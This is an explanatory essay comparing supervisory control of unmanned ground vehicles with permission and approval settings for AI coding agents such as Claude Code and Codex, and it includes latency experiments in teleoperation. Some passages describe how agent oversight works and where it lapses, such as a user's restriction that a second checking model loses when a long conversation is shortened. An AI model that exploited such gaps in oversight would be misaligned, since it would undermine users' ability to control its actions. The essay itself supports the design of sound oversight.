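# Supervisory control of unmanned ground vehicles as a model for AI agents with graded autonomy

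## Remote operation, supervisory control and autonomy in ground vehicles

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) travels on the ground with no person aboard. Armies use UGVs to scout, clear mines, carry supplies and bring back the wounded. Bomb squads send them to suspicious packages, space agencies drive them on Mars, and warehouses and farms use them to move goods and spray crops. A person can drive a UGV from a distance, or the vehicle can drive itself. Supervisory control is between the two. A person sets goals, watches and steps in when necessary, while the vehicle carries out the steps needed to reach those goals.

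People who deploy AI agents now face a similar range of choices. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Its owner can make it ask before every action or let it work unattended for hours. Graded autonomy means setting how much freedom the agent has according to the task, the action or its track record. Engineers have worked on this problem in vehicles since the 1960s. Does their way of dividing decisions between person and machine work for agents, and where does it fail?

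### Where the driving decisions come from

Gage (1995), in *UGV History 101*, a short survey from a US Navy laboratory, listed several ways to classify UGVs, by purpose, terrain, or whether they have wheels, tracks or legs. Gage chose to classify them by what determines the vehicle's path, because navigation and control were the hardest technical problem for most of the systems in the survey. In remote operation, or teleoperation, an operator outside the vehicle guides it. An autonomous vehicle determines its own course with onboard sensors and computers. Supervisory control covers "the myriad of control schemes" that combine the operator's inputs with those of the onboard sensors. Gage left out vehicles that run on rails or follow a painted line because their path is fixed in advance.

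Supervisory control, the middle category, is therefore very wide, and the person's share of the work varies considerably within it. PROWLER, a six-wheeled sentry vehicle of the 1980s, followed a preprogrammed patrol path, avoided some obstacles and sent video to an operator who could override its computers. For planetary rovers, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed one scheme in which the operator marks a path on a picture from the vehicle, and another in which a person plans a whole route on a map made from orbit and the rover follows it using its own stereo vision.

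Gage's categories describe where a vehicle's decisions come from and do not rank its capability. In 1987 the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a US defence research project, crossed 0.6 km of rolling ground by itself at up to 3 km/h. A year later the US Marine Corps began demonstrations of its TeleOperated Vehicle, a military truck controlled through a fibre-optic cable that could reach 30 km. Its operators drove it across country at high speed, used it to detect chemical agents and fired its machine gun. The remotely driven truck was much more capable because a person could see through its cameras and decide what it should do.

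The word "onboard" makes the definition of autonomy narrower than it needs to be. Shakey, the late-1960s robot that Gage counts as the first major mobile robot project, did its navigation on a mainframe connected by radio. Where the program runs matters for the radio link, but for dividing up decisions it matters much less than whether a person or a program chooses the path. Requiring the program to run onboard would also exclude AI agents, whose models usually run in data centres far from the files the agents edit.

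### One trip, five roles

The theory of supervisory control owes most to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, traces it to Sheridan's interest in spaceflight, where signals take so long to arrive that controllers on Earth cannot steer a distant craft in real time. Sheridan's solution was to split the control intelligence between the ground and the craft. The later, general version has two computers. One takes the operator's commands and offers advice. The other runs the task, which for a UGV is driving, and the operator never deals with it directly in normal operation.

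That leaves the person with five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists them in their usual order as planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. They are easiest to see on a single trip. *Operational and Technical Requirements*, a chapter of a 2002 study by the US National Research Council, describes a suitable vehicle, a scout that runs 1 to 5 km ahead of its controller and finds its own way over new ground. Suppose a crew wants to know whether a bridge 3 km ahead is still standing.

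Planning happens before the vehicle moves or receives any instructions. The operator makes all the decisions, choosing the bridge, the side of the valley to approach from, the ground to avoid and when to give up. The operator's computer may supply maps or propose routes.

The operator then has to turn the plan into instructions that the vehicle can execute. They send a short message over the link with a destination, some forbidden areas, a speed limit and the conditions under which the vehicle should stop and call the operator. The operator also decides how much to specify, and the vehicle's software determines the rest.

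Once the vehicle sets off, it makes the driving decisions, such as how to steer between rocks, when to slow for a ditch and how to get around a fallen tree. It sends back its position, its condition and an occasional picture. The operator only has to check that the trip still matches the plan, and may make small adjustments such as lowering the speed limit. If the vehicle drives well, the operator has time for other work, possibly including supervising other vehicles.

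Halfway to the bridge, the vehicle reaches a flooded ford. It stops and sends a picture with a request for help to the operator, who decides what to do. Hawley and colleagues describe two forms of intervention. The operator can update the instructions ("go round by the north") in a single message, after which the vehicle resumes driving. Or the operator can take direct control and drive through the water by joystick, which needs a steady stream of video from the vehicle and steering commands to it until the operator hands back control. The operator can also intervene without a request from the vehicle. For example, the operator may hear by radio that friendly troops have just moved up to the bridge, information the vehicle has no way of getting.

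In Sheridan's scheme, the operator learns after the trip. The operator might see in the log that the vehicle misclassified tall grass as a wall and lost twenty minutes, and so send it by the road next time. Such reviews improve the operator's mental model of how the vehicle behaves, though the vehicle itself may not change.

Sheridan arranged the five roles in three nested loops. Monitoring loops back on itself, intervening leads back to instructing, and learning leads back to planning. On the bridge trip these loops would take seconds, minutes and perhaps days. Chen and colleagues point out that the need to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. An operator who had checked the river level beforehand might have avoided the stop at the ford.

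### Ten levels of automation

The five roles describe the person's job but not how much the machine may do before it consults anyone. Researchers usually describe that with a ten-step scale, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version in 2000. The scale is condensed below.

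| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts on its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
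| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Authority passes from the operator to the vehicle across levels 5, 6 and 7. At the flooded ford, for example, the vehicle may have worked out a detour. At level 5, it proposes the detour and doesn't move until the operator approves. At level 6, it announces the detour, waits perhaps thirty seconds for a veto, and goes if there is none. At level 7, it takes the detour and then reports it, so the operator can only correct the result.

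The detour may be the same at all three levels, but the vehicle behaves differently if the operator is busy, asleep or cut off and does not respond. At level 5 it waits, at level 6 it takes the detour, and at level 7 it is already moving. If the radio fails just after a level 6 vehicle announces its detour, the vehicle drives off before anyone has had a chance to object, unless its designers made it confirm that the message arrived.

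A small difference in wording changes what level 7 requires of the computer. In the version that Hawley and colleagues take from Sheridan, the computer acts and then "necessarily informs" the operator, so a report is guaranteed. In Chen and colleagues' version, it informs the operator "as necessary", which allows the computer to judge when a report is due and brings level 7 close to level 9.

The scale fits Gage's categories only roughly. Level 1 is remote operation and level 10 is autonomous operation, with supervisory control somewhere between. A strict definition of supervisory control requires the computer to run part of the task itself. Under that definition, supervisory control begins at level 5, because at levels 2 to 4 the computer only advises and the person still does the driving. Hawley and colleagues cite Sheridan's remark that control at either extreme is the exception, although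 laymen tend to think of automation as all or nothing.

A single level of autonomy is also too coarse to describe a whole vehicle. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied their levels of automation separately to four stages of handling information: acquiring it, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A scout vehicle might gather pictures and pick out other vehicles in them without help, but leave every decision about them to its operator. They also argued, as Hawley and colleagues report, that designers should keep people actively involved even if this somewhat reduces theoretical performance. The right level for a function depends on how reliable the automation is, how bad a failure would be and how the automation affects the operator, who may become overloaded, lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much or forget how to do the job by hand.

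### Four classes of military vehicle

The US Army wanted unmanned vehicles for its Future Combat Systems programme but had no specific operational requirements for them, so the National Research Council committee defined four classes of vehicle and invented an example of each. The committee then rated how heavily each class would depend on various technologies, from 0 (no need) to 5 (high need).

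| Class | Example | The person's part | Need for communications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperated | Searcher, a small robot for buildings and tunnels | One dedicated operator controls every move | 5 |
| Semiautonomous preceder/follower | Donkey, a supply carrier | Marks the path, answers requests for guidance | 3 |
| Platform-centric autonomous | Wingman, a partner to a crewed combat vehicle | Assigns tasks, rules on the use of weapons | 3 |
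| Network-centric autonomous | Hunter-Killer, a team that lays ambushes | Programs the mission, may have to approve the attack | 5 |

A follower such as the Donkey drives along a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs" that a person or another vehicle has laid. It can go up to 1 km off the trail to get around an obstacle. The scout on the bridge trip is a preceder, which belongs to the same class but navigates better and so needs no trail.

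As the vehicles take over more of the driving, the communications ratings first drop, when the operator no longer steers, but return to the maximum for the Hunter-Killer, whose members have to exchange information with each other and with the wider force. The human–robot interaction ratings are also uneven, at 5, 2, 4 and 4. The Wingman scores higher than the less autonomous Donkey, presumably because it works beside a section leader who has to direct it while keeping track of the battle.

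The Wingman also best illustrates why one level per machine is not enough. It would move into position on its own, within limits set by the section leader. If it came under fire, it would immediately take programmed action, such as changing its location. But it would need a person's go or no-go decision on its recommended calls for fire, which is level 5. The committee graded autonomy by action within a single vehicle, with the tightest control on actions that could kill someone.

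The committee said it spent "considerable time" on where supervised vehicles end and autonomous ones begin. It decided that an autonomous army vehicle must get from A to B without an operator's help on the way and be able to carry out its mission in a hostile environment. The second condition is demanding and specific to armies. The committee thought that an unarmed person should not be able to put an autonomous scout out of action by throwing a blanket over its sensors. A person still assigns the mission to a vehicle that meets both conditions.

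The job doesn't determine the class either. The committee noted that engineers could build a teleoperated Donkey or an autonomous Searcher. This supports reading all of these schemes as describing an arrangement between people and a machine, which the people can change without changing the task.

### Sharing control and trading it

Two vehicles at the same level can still divide the work differently in time. Under shared control, the person and the computer act at the same time on different parts of the task. Under traded control, they take turns. Hawley and colleagues, following Sheridan, say that designers of shared control must decide which tasks go to the person and which to the computer, while designers of traded control must decide when the computer should take over and when the person should take control back. Their example of trading is the operator of a Patriot air defence missile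 battery who switches the system from semi-automatic to automatic to counter a ballistic missile.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give robot examples of shared and traded control. In one form of shared control, safeguarding, the person keeps most of the authority and the robot acts to prevent accidents. In another, the robot combines the operator's instructions with its own assessment of the surroundings, so pushing the joystick left makes it turn left while avoiding the wall. In traded control, the operator gives the robot a single instruction, or a series of points to visit, and then leaves it to drive. Crandall and colleagues list supervisory control as a separate category, while Gage's broader definition covers all three.

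Neither arrangement has won out, at least on the road. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the choice as a continuing debate about the pitfalls of automation. Traded control depends on the hand-off, the passing of a decision from machine to person or back. If the operator took the joystick at the flooded ford, there were two hand-offs, one when the vehicle stopped for the operator's decision and another when the operator returned control. Shared control has fewer hand-offs, but it can be harder to tell afterwards whose decision caused an accident.

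AI agents can trade control with their users or share it. An agent that pauses for permission before a tool call (a single action through one of its tools) is trading control. If the user keeps editing a document while the agent rewrites another part of it, they are sharing control.

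## How AI agents are given more or less autonomy

Whether an agent pauses before a tool call depends mainly on the software around its model. The model, usually a large language model, only produces text, which can be a reply to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to open a file. The surrounding program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request, and this loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool, or until a person or a limit in the program stops it.

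Researchers disagree about how much more than this loop a system needs to count as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition and noted that even leading AI companies emphasise different properties. The loop is enough for questions of control, though, because apart from its replies to the user, an agent affects the world only through tool calls, and the surrounding program can stop any of them.

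### Where a person can enter the loop

Before the agent starts, the user writes the task, chooses the agent's tools and sets rules for their use. The user can also ask for a plan and block all changes until they approve it. While the agent is running, the program can pause at a tool call to request approval, and the user can interrupt with a new message. Afterwards, the user can review the changes and undo the bad ones. This process includes all five of Sheridan's roles, although learning is easy to miss. The user might learn from a bad run, for example, and add a line to the agent's standing instructions or ban a command.

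In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, instructions influence what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program enforces permission rules regardless of what the model tries. For each tool call, the program first looks for a rule that denies it, and a match blocks the call in every permission mode. If no rule denies the call, the program applies the session's permission mode, which may settle whether the call runs, and then any rules that allow particular actions. As Anthropic describes the sequence, only a call that is still unresolved goes to a person for a decision, or to code that the developer has put in the person's place.

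In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can type "don't push" to tell the agent not to send its changes to the shared copy of the code. A second model checks the agent's actions against such remarks, but it finds them by rereading the conversation. If the program shortens a long conversation and the remark drops out, the second model can no longer enforce it. Users who need a guarantee have to write a deny rule.

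### Settings in two current products

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar controls for the company's coding agent, Codex. The two products arrange their settings differently, but both cover the same four preferences.

| What the user wants | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To approve nearly everything | Manual mode asks before most file edits, system commands and network use | A read-only setting with approval on request asks before edits, commands and network use |
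| To allow listed actions | Allow rules let chosen actions through; "don't ask" mode refuses whatever would otherwise need approval | The "untrusted" policy runs commands known to be safe and asks about the rest |
| To see a plan first | Plan mode explores and proposes, and normally edits nothing until the user approves | Read-only mode lets the user discuss a plan without changes |
| To leave it running | Auto mode has a second model check actions; "bypass permissions" mode drops nearly all checks | The "never" policy turns off approval requests |

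Coding agents now start with more autonomy than they once did. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Codex's standard preset also lets the agent read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but the agent needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

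Codex has two separate kinds of limit, which users can combine freely. Its sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces, determines what the agent can technically do, and its approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. If approval requests are turned off, Codex runs unattended at any level of access. It can't change anything in a read-only sandbox, but with full access it can delete the user's files. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how much the user has risked.

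Limits can also apply to individual actions within a session. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows network connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a scout vehicle's crew could use a map to let the vehicle drive freely on known roads but require approval before it enters a village.

### Five roles for the user

Researchers have tried to describe agent autonomy in terms that outlast product settings, which change every few months. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on the model, they keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level and give the agent the same request, for help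 understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an **operator**, who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. Microsoft Copilot is an example. At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**, who edits the agent's draft plan and divides up the work. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and either can take over from the other.

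At level 3, the user is a **consultant** and no longer does much of the work. The agent plans and carries out the research but regularly asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take control or edit its output directly. Google's Gemini Deep Research is at this level.

At level 4 the user becomes an **approver**. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments, and contacts the user only when it can't get past an obstacle, such as needing a database password, or wants to take a consequential action. It chooses a format for the final report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what sort of report the user wants. At level 5 the user is an **observer**, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

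Feng and colleagues' names for user roles can confuse readers who work on vehicles. Their "operator" does most of the job personally, so the operator of a supervised UGV is closer to their "consultant" or "approver".

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision. OpenAI's two kinds of limit correspond closely to this distinction, since the sandbox restricts agency and the approval policy restricts autonomy.

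Under one proposed framework, an outside body would issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, an evaluator would first run the agent alone, then add user involvement step by step until the agent passed a chosen score. The test would therefore find the least help with which the agent can succeed. This is useful to know, but it fits awkwardly with the framework's treatment of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. An excellent agent designed to ask before every action could pass the first round if the evaluator switched the questions off, and it would then be rated level 5.

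### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a team at ExxonMobil, gives each system two ratings. Its capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what it can do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation. Its allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, describes what the organisation permits it to do.

At A1 the agent performs single tasks when a person calls it. At A2 it advises and people act. At A3 it carries out multi-step work under supervision, and a person must approve each action unless it is reversible or protected in some other way. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

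The procedure starts with the system's capability, which limits its autonomy, so a system at capability level C3 can have autonomy level A3 at most. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether people could undo it and who would be responsible for it, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues compare a system given less autonomy than its capability allows to an employee who can do a job but still needs a manager's signature. They applied the procedure to one of their company's data engineering agents, which they rated as highly capable but limited to a lower level of autonomy.

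Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may warrant more freedom within a narrow scope, but the ceiling in their table limits a C1 system to A1, at which it acts only when a person calls it. A thermostat would break that rule, and so would Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which is safe to leave running because it can do so little.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy with five levels of agency, which range from reasoning over supplied text, through reading outside sources, to making changes that are hard to undo. An agent that reads new legislation around the clock and posts summaries to an internal page can have high autonomy because it can't alter any official record. An agent that files contracts needs more checks, even if it uses the same model. In this scheme, the limit on an agent's autonomy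 depends more on what its tools can do than on the model's general ability.

Permission can also depend on an agent's track record. An organisation might begin by requiring approval for every consequential action, then relax the requirement for kinds of action that the agent has handled reliably. People can't approve each step in a long chain, and a record gives them some basis for deciding which approvals to drop. But the record has to cover the same kind of action, since two hundred good edits are weak evidence about how an agent will handle a deployment. The record may also go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose requiring developers to renew an agent's certificate after a change to its model, tools or surroundings, and it seems sensible to reassess a track record after such changes too.

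In Claude Code's Manual mode, a request to approve one system command can include an option to approve it and switch the whole session to auto mode, regardless of how well the agent has performed so far.

### Vehicle schemes and agent levels side by side

The table below sets the vehicle schemes beside the older ten-level scale and Feng and colleagues' roles. The matches are approximate.

| Vehicle scheme | Older scale | User's role | Coding agent |
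| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote operation: a person steers throughout | Below 5 | Operator | The programmer writes the code and the agent offers suggestions |
| Supervisory control: a person sometimes takes the joystick | Varies | Collaborator | The programmer rewrites part of the agent's work and hands it back |
| Supervisory control: the vehicle waits for approval | 5 | Consultant or approver | The agent waits for approval of its plan, or of a single command |
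| Supervisory control: a person has a set time to object | 6 | No close match | No close match in the settings above |
| Supervisory control: the vehicle acts and then reports | 7 | Approver, between approvals | The agent edits files at once and the programmer reviews the changes later |
| Autonomous operation: a person assigns the mission and can call it off | Above 7 | Observer | The agent runs without approval requests and keeps a log |

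None of the settings above matches level 6, because none announces an action and then guarantees thirty seconds to object. A user who happens to be watching can still interrupt an agent, but software companies seem to prefer to treat silence as a refusal. When Claude Code runs from a script with nobody at the keyboard, it starts in Manual mode unless the user has chosen another, and refuses any call that needs an approval it can't get. Unlike a level 5 vehicle, it can then carry on with another part of the job, so it doesn't fit any level of the older scale.

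Manual mode doesn't fit neatly into Feng and colleagues' levels either. The agent makes the plan, as at level 3 or 4, but needs approval before most of its actions, as at level 1. Each of their levels describes both who plans and who authorises, which usually change together but don't have to. The older scale is easier to apply because it describes one decision at a time, so each action that needs approval is at level 5.

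Direct takeover also doesn't fit the order of the autonomy levels. In a vehicle, an operator who otherwise leaves the driving alone uses the joystick as a last resort. Feng and colleagues require direct takeover only at level 2, and an agent at level 3 may not offer it. Someone who supervises a coding agent from a distance but can still rewrite its files is a consultant most of the time and a collaborator while editing.

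### One bug fix at several levels

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery. A programmer opens Claude Code in plan mode and asks it to find the bug, fix it and deploy the fix to the servers that customers use.

The agent reads the code and proposes a change. The programmer replies that the same mistake may affect refunds, and the agent revises its plan. At this stage the programmer acts as a consultant. The programmer then approves the plan and chooses auto mode for the rest of the work.

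The agent now edits files in the project without asking. The programmer can compare the old and new versions whenever they like, so the edits are at level 7 of the older scale. By default, auto mode also lets the agent push the changes to a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) and open a pull request, which asks colleagues to merge the branch into the main version. Anthropic's default rules stop the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from deploying to production.

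The programmer's initial instruction to "deploy the fix" may not be enough. To lift this kind of block, the user has to name the action and say specifically what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action only once. So the programmer reads the changes, approves the pull request and tells the agent exactly what to deploy and where. For the merge and the deployment, the programmer is an approver and the agent is at level 5.

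A block doesn't end the session, so the agent can write more tests while the deployment waits for the programmer. It is then at level 5 for the deployment and level 7 for the tests. Later the programmer might have the agent read the error logs overnight, with no permission to change anything, and look at the results in the morning, which is close to an observer's role.

The same model could be used throughout. Zheng and colleagues rate advanced coding agents at C4, which would allow A4, but the shop has kept the deployment at A3. Autonomy also depends on the product. Codex's standard preset would ask for approval before pushing a branch to a shared server, because the push needs the network, while Claude Code's auto mode allows it.

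### Should designers give up on levels?

Unmanned vehicles have the same difficulty. Because of it, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and even counter-productive.

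One complaint was that levels suggest a vehicle can stay at a single setting for a whole mission. Functions that run at the same time may need different settings, as with the Wingman. The shop's agent is a software example because it waits for approval of one action while it carries out another.

The task force also criticized how the military services used the levels. It said Sheridan's scale was a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but the services had turned it into a development plan in which each level was a milestone on the way to the next. This shifted money towards the computer's functions and away from the combined performance of computer and operator. The resulting vehicles were brittle. They worked in the conditions their designers had expected but needed extra staff in other conditions.

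The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine each system in three ways instead. They should ask which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and how that division changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. They should also look for the drawbacks of added autonomy, such as a system that follows its plan efficiently but is slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense. For the online shop, this would mean deciding whether the programmer or a manager authorises deployments, and whether the answer changes during a busy sales weekend, which a single number from 1 to 5 can't specify.

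I think the objection is weaker against Feng and colleagues than against the military roadmaps. Their levels describe the user's role, so the levels can't easily draw attention away from the person, and Feng and colleagues say outright that more autonomy doesn't simply make a better agent. The objection is stronger against their certificates. A customer would learn from a level 4 certificate that the shop's agent contacts its user about consequential actions, but not which actions its designers consider consequential, which is most of what the customer needs to know.

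Automation researchers still disagree about whether levels of automation are a useful concept. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such frameworks help people design highly automated systems and question how well they predict human performance. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends them, arguing that a modified account of the trade-offs between degrees of automation can answer some of the doubts about their value in design.

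Levels of autonomy are also worth keeping because they help assign responsibility. Zheng and colleagues describe who should deal with or answer for a failure at each level. At A1, the person who called the agent corrects the mistake. At A3, the agent's mistakes are actions, which a supervisor should catch or reverse. At A4, nobody supervises the steps, so responsibility usually lies with whoever set the goal and limits, and at A5 it lies with the organisation that delegated the authority. Safin and Balta likewise use levels to decide where to put checks and who is accountable for each decision. Users would benefit from that clarity. Lassiter and Bent describe research in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

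This reply works only if the level is assigned to each action rather than to the agent as a whole. Safin and Balta make this point about checkpoints (fixed pauses for review), which move the agent towards level 4 at that step without changing the rest of the run. The Defense Science Board also wanted designers to allocate responsibilities explicitly, function by function, so the two sides disagree less on this than they seem to. If the shop's new code starts charging customers three times for delivery, knowing that the company bought a level 4 agent won't help much. The shop needs a record of who approved that deployment and what they saw first.

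## Delay between the machine and its supervisor

Approvals and interventions only work if they reach the machine in time. In remote driving, most of the delay, or latency, usually comes from the communication link. Video takes time to reach the operator, and the operator's commands take time to travel back. The video is normally slower because it contains much more data. Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, collected measurements from several real systems. A 3G phone connection had an average round trip of 0.12 seconds, with peaks of more than a second. A satellite link between Washington, DC and California took about 0.75 seconds.

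The vehicle's own steering can add to the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a test in which the vehicle usually followed steering commands quickly but sometimes took up to 0.75 seconds. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

### Steering by an old picture

Suppose a vehicle is drifting left on a straight road, and its operator sees everything 0.6 seconds late. The operator steers right, but the command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive. For 0.9 seconds the screen keeps showing the vehicle drifting left, so the operator turns the wheel further. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the vehicle is turning right too sharply. The operator then overcorrects to the left, and the vehicle begins to weave. With no delay, the same operator would have eased off as soon as the vehicle began to straighten.

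Like human drivers, software that steers by delayed camera pictures starts to weave, and it leaves the road if the delay is long enough.

The vehicle also covers ground before any response can take effect:

distance travelled before a response = speed × delay

At 10 m/s (36 km/h) with a delay of 0.9 seconds, a vehicle travels 9 m between an obstacle appearing and the brake command arriving, even if the operator reacts instantly. It covers 6 m before the operator sees the obstacle and another 3 m before the command reaches it. An operator who needs a second to react adds 10 m, and the vehicle then needs more distance to brake.

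### Moving and waiting

Operators can avoid the weaving by making a small move, stopping, and waiting to see the result. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and his MIT colleague William Ferrell (1963) measured how delay affected the time people took to do a simple task with remote-controlled arms. They found that, under certain circumstances, they could predict this time from measurements that didn't depend on the delay. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) reported that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously, and extended the prediction to more complex tasks.

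The calculation is roughly this:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without delay and requires eight waits. With a 3-second delay and an operator who needs 0.2 seconds to react, the task will take about 46 seconds. The operator can finish sooner by making longer moves between waits. Ferrell called these moves "open-loop" because the operator makes them without feedback, so a mistake early in a long move goes uncorrected until the operator next stops to check.

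Moving and then waiting suits a robot arm, which can hold still during the delay. A vehicle at speed would have to stop every few metres, so remote drivers tend to slow down, or to keep up their speed and accept more errors.

### Drawing the vehicle where it is now

A predictive display gives the operator an estimate of the machine's present state to steer by. Sheridan (1984), in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, described an early version. The operator's commands go both to the remote machine and to a computer model of it. The computer draws the model as a line figure over the delayed video, where the real machine should be when the commands arrive. The operator can steer the line figure without waiting, and the machine in the video follows it one round trip later. If the operator pauses for one round trip, the two coincide. The technique shortened various manipulation tasks at delays of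 1 to 3 seconds. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, Sheridan attributed the time saved to several fewer cycles of moving and waiting.

The line figure depends on a good model of the machine. Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues wanted a method that could work without one on fast military trucks. Their predictor keeps a running estimate of each signal, such as the truck's speed or heading. When a delayed report arrives, the predictor compares the report with its estimate for the moment it describes, then corrects the current estimate in proportion to the error. A second version averages the heading estimate with one from a simple model of the truck's steering.

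### Experiments with remote drivers

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route by joystick. They delayed the control signal by 0 to 500 milliseconds (ms), in steps of 100 ms. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. The drivers' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, in ways that suggest they were already working harder.

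The researchers propose a maximum allowable delay of 400 ms, partly because neither speed nor brain activity changed significantly between 400 and 500 ms. But the experiment had only ten participants, so it may have been too small to detect a change.

In *Evaluating mobility vs. latency in unmanned ground vehicles*, Gorsich, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018) looked for a general relationship between delay and driving performance. They combined new simulator runs with data from earlier studies, covering three vehicle types, three courses and delays from 0 to 1 second. In the new runs, described in the same team's slides (Cole, Crean and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating Mobility Performance of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*), seven members of the research team drove a simulated military vehicle along the centreline of a winding road as fast as they could. As the delay increased, average speed fell and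 the drivers strayed further from the line. The team fitted exponential curves to the combined data, which designers can use as a benchmark for vehicles with more autonomy. The curves only cover following a path, so they are a poor guide to driving in traffic.

Practice had a mixed effect. After training, Cole and colleagues' drivers went faster but also strayed further from the centreline.

*High Latency Unmanned Ground Vehicle Teleoperation Enhancement by Presentation of Estimated Future* (Moniruzzaman, Rassau and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effects. Ten people drove in a realistic racing game, on a 2 km road with traffic and a 1.5 km off-road track. They drove each course once without delay and three times with a delay of 0.9 seconds. In two of the delayed runs, software altered the delayed picture to resemble the current view. One version slid the picture sideways as the driver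 turned the wheel, and the other also zoomed in according to the vehicle's speed.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay, sliding picture | Delay, sliding and zooming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road: average time | 171 s | 523 s | 390 s | 409 s |
| Road: swerves over the edge | 17 | 86 | 29 | 21 |
| Road: times fully off the road | 1 | 37 | 5 | 8 |
| Off-road: average time | 126 s | 311 s | 286 s | 274 s |
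| Off-road: swerves over the edge | 11 | 90 | 53 | 43 |
| Off-road: times fully off the track | 0 | 35 | 7 | 7 |

The counts are totals for all ten drivers. Delay tripled the average driving time. The altered pictures prevented most of the departures from the road but recovered a much smaller share of the lost time. The comparison with undelayed driving overstates the effect of delay, because the undelayed picture was also sharper and ran at 60 frames per second instead of 10. The comparison among the three delayed conditions is fairer because they had the same frame rate.

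Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues also used a delay of about 0.9 seconds, but it added only about 5% to the average time their 19 drivers took to drive a simulated military truck round an 810 m track. The delay roughly doubled the drivers' tracking error, which is the area between the truck's path and the centreline. Dividing that area by the length of the track gives an average distance from the centreline of about 0.8 m without delay and 1.7 m with it.

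The difference is probably because Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues rejected any run with an average speed below 25 mph (40 km/h). Their drivers couldn't slow down much, so they became less accurate. Moniruzzaman and colleagues' drivers could choose their speed, and on the road they slowed from 46 to 14 km/h. An experiment that measured only time or only accuracy could therefore miss most of the loss in performance caused by delay.

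At 14 km/h, a vehicle covers 3.5 m in 0.9 seconds. The 5G system, limited to 20 km/h, covers about 4 m during its longest steering delay. The similar distances suggest that people who can choose their speed prefer to travel no more than about a car's length per delay, though two cases are far too few to establish a rule. The drivers in Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues' study covered nearly 12 m per delay.

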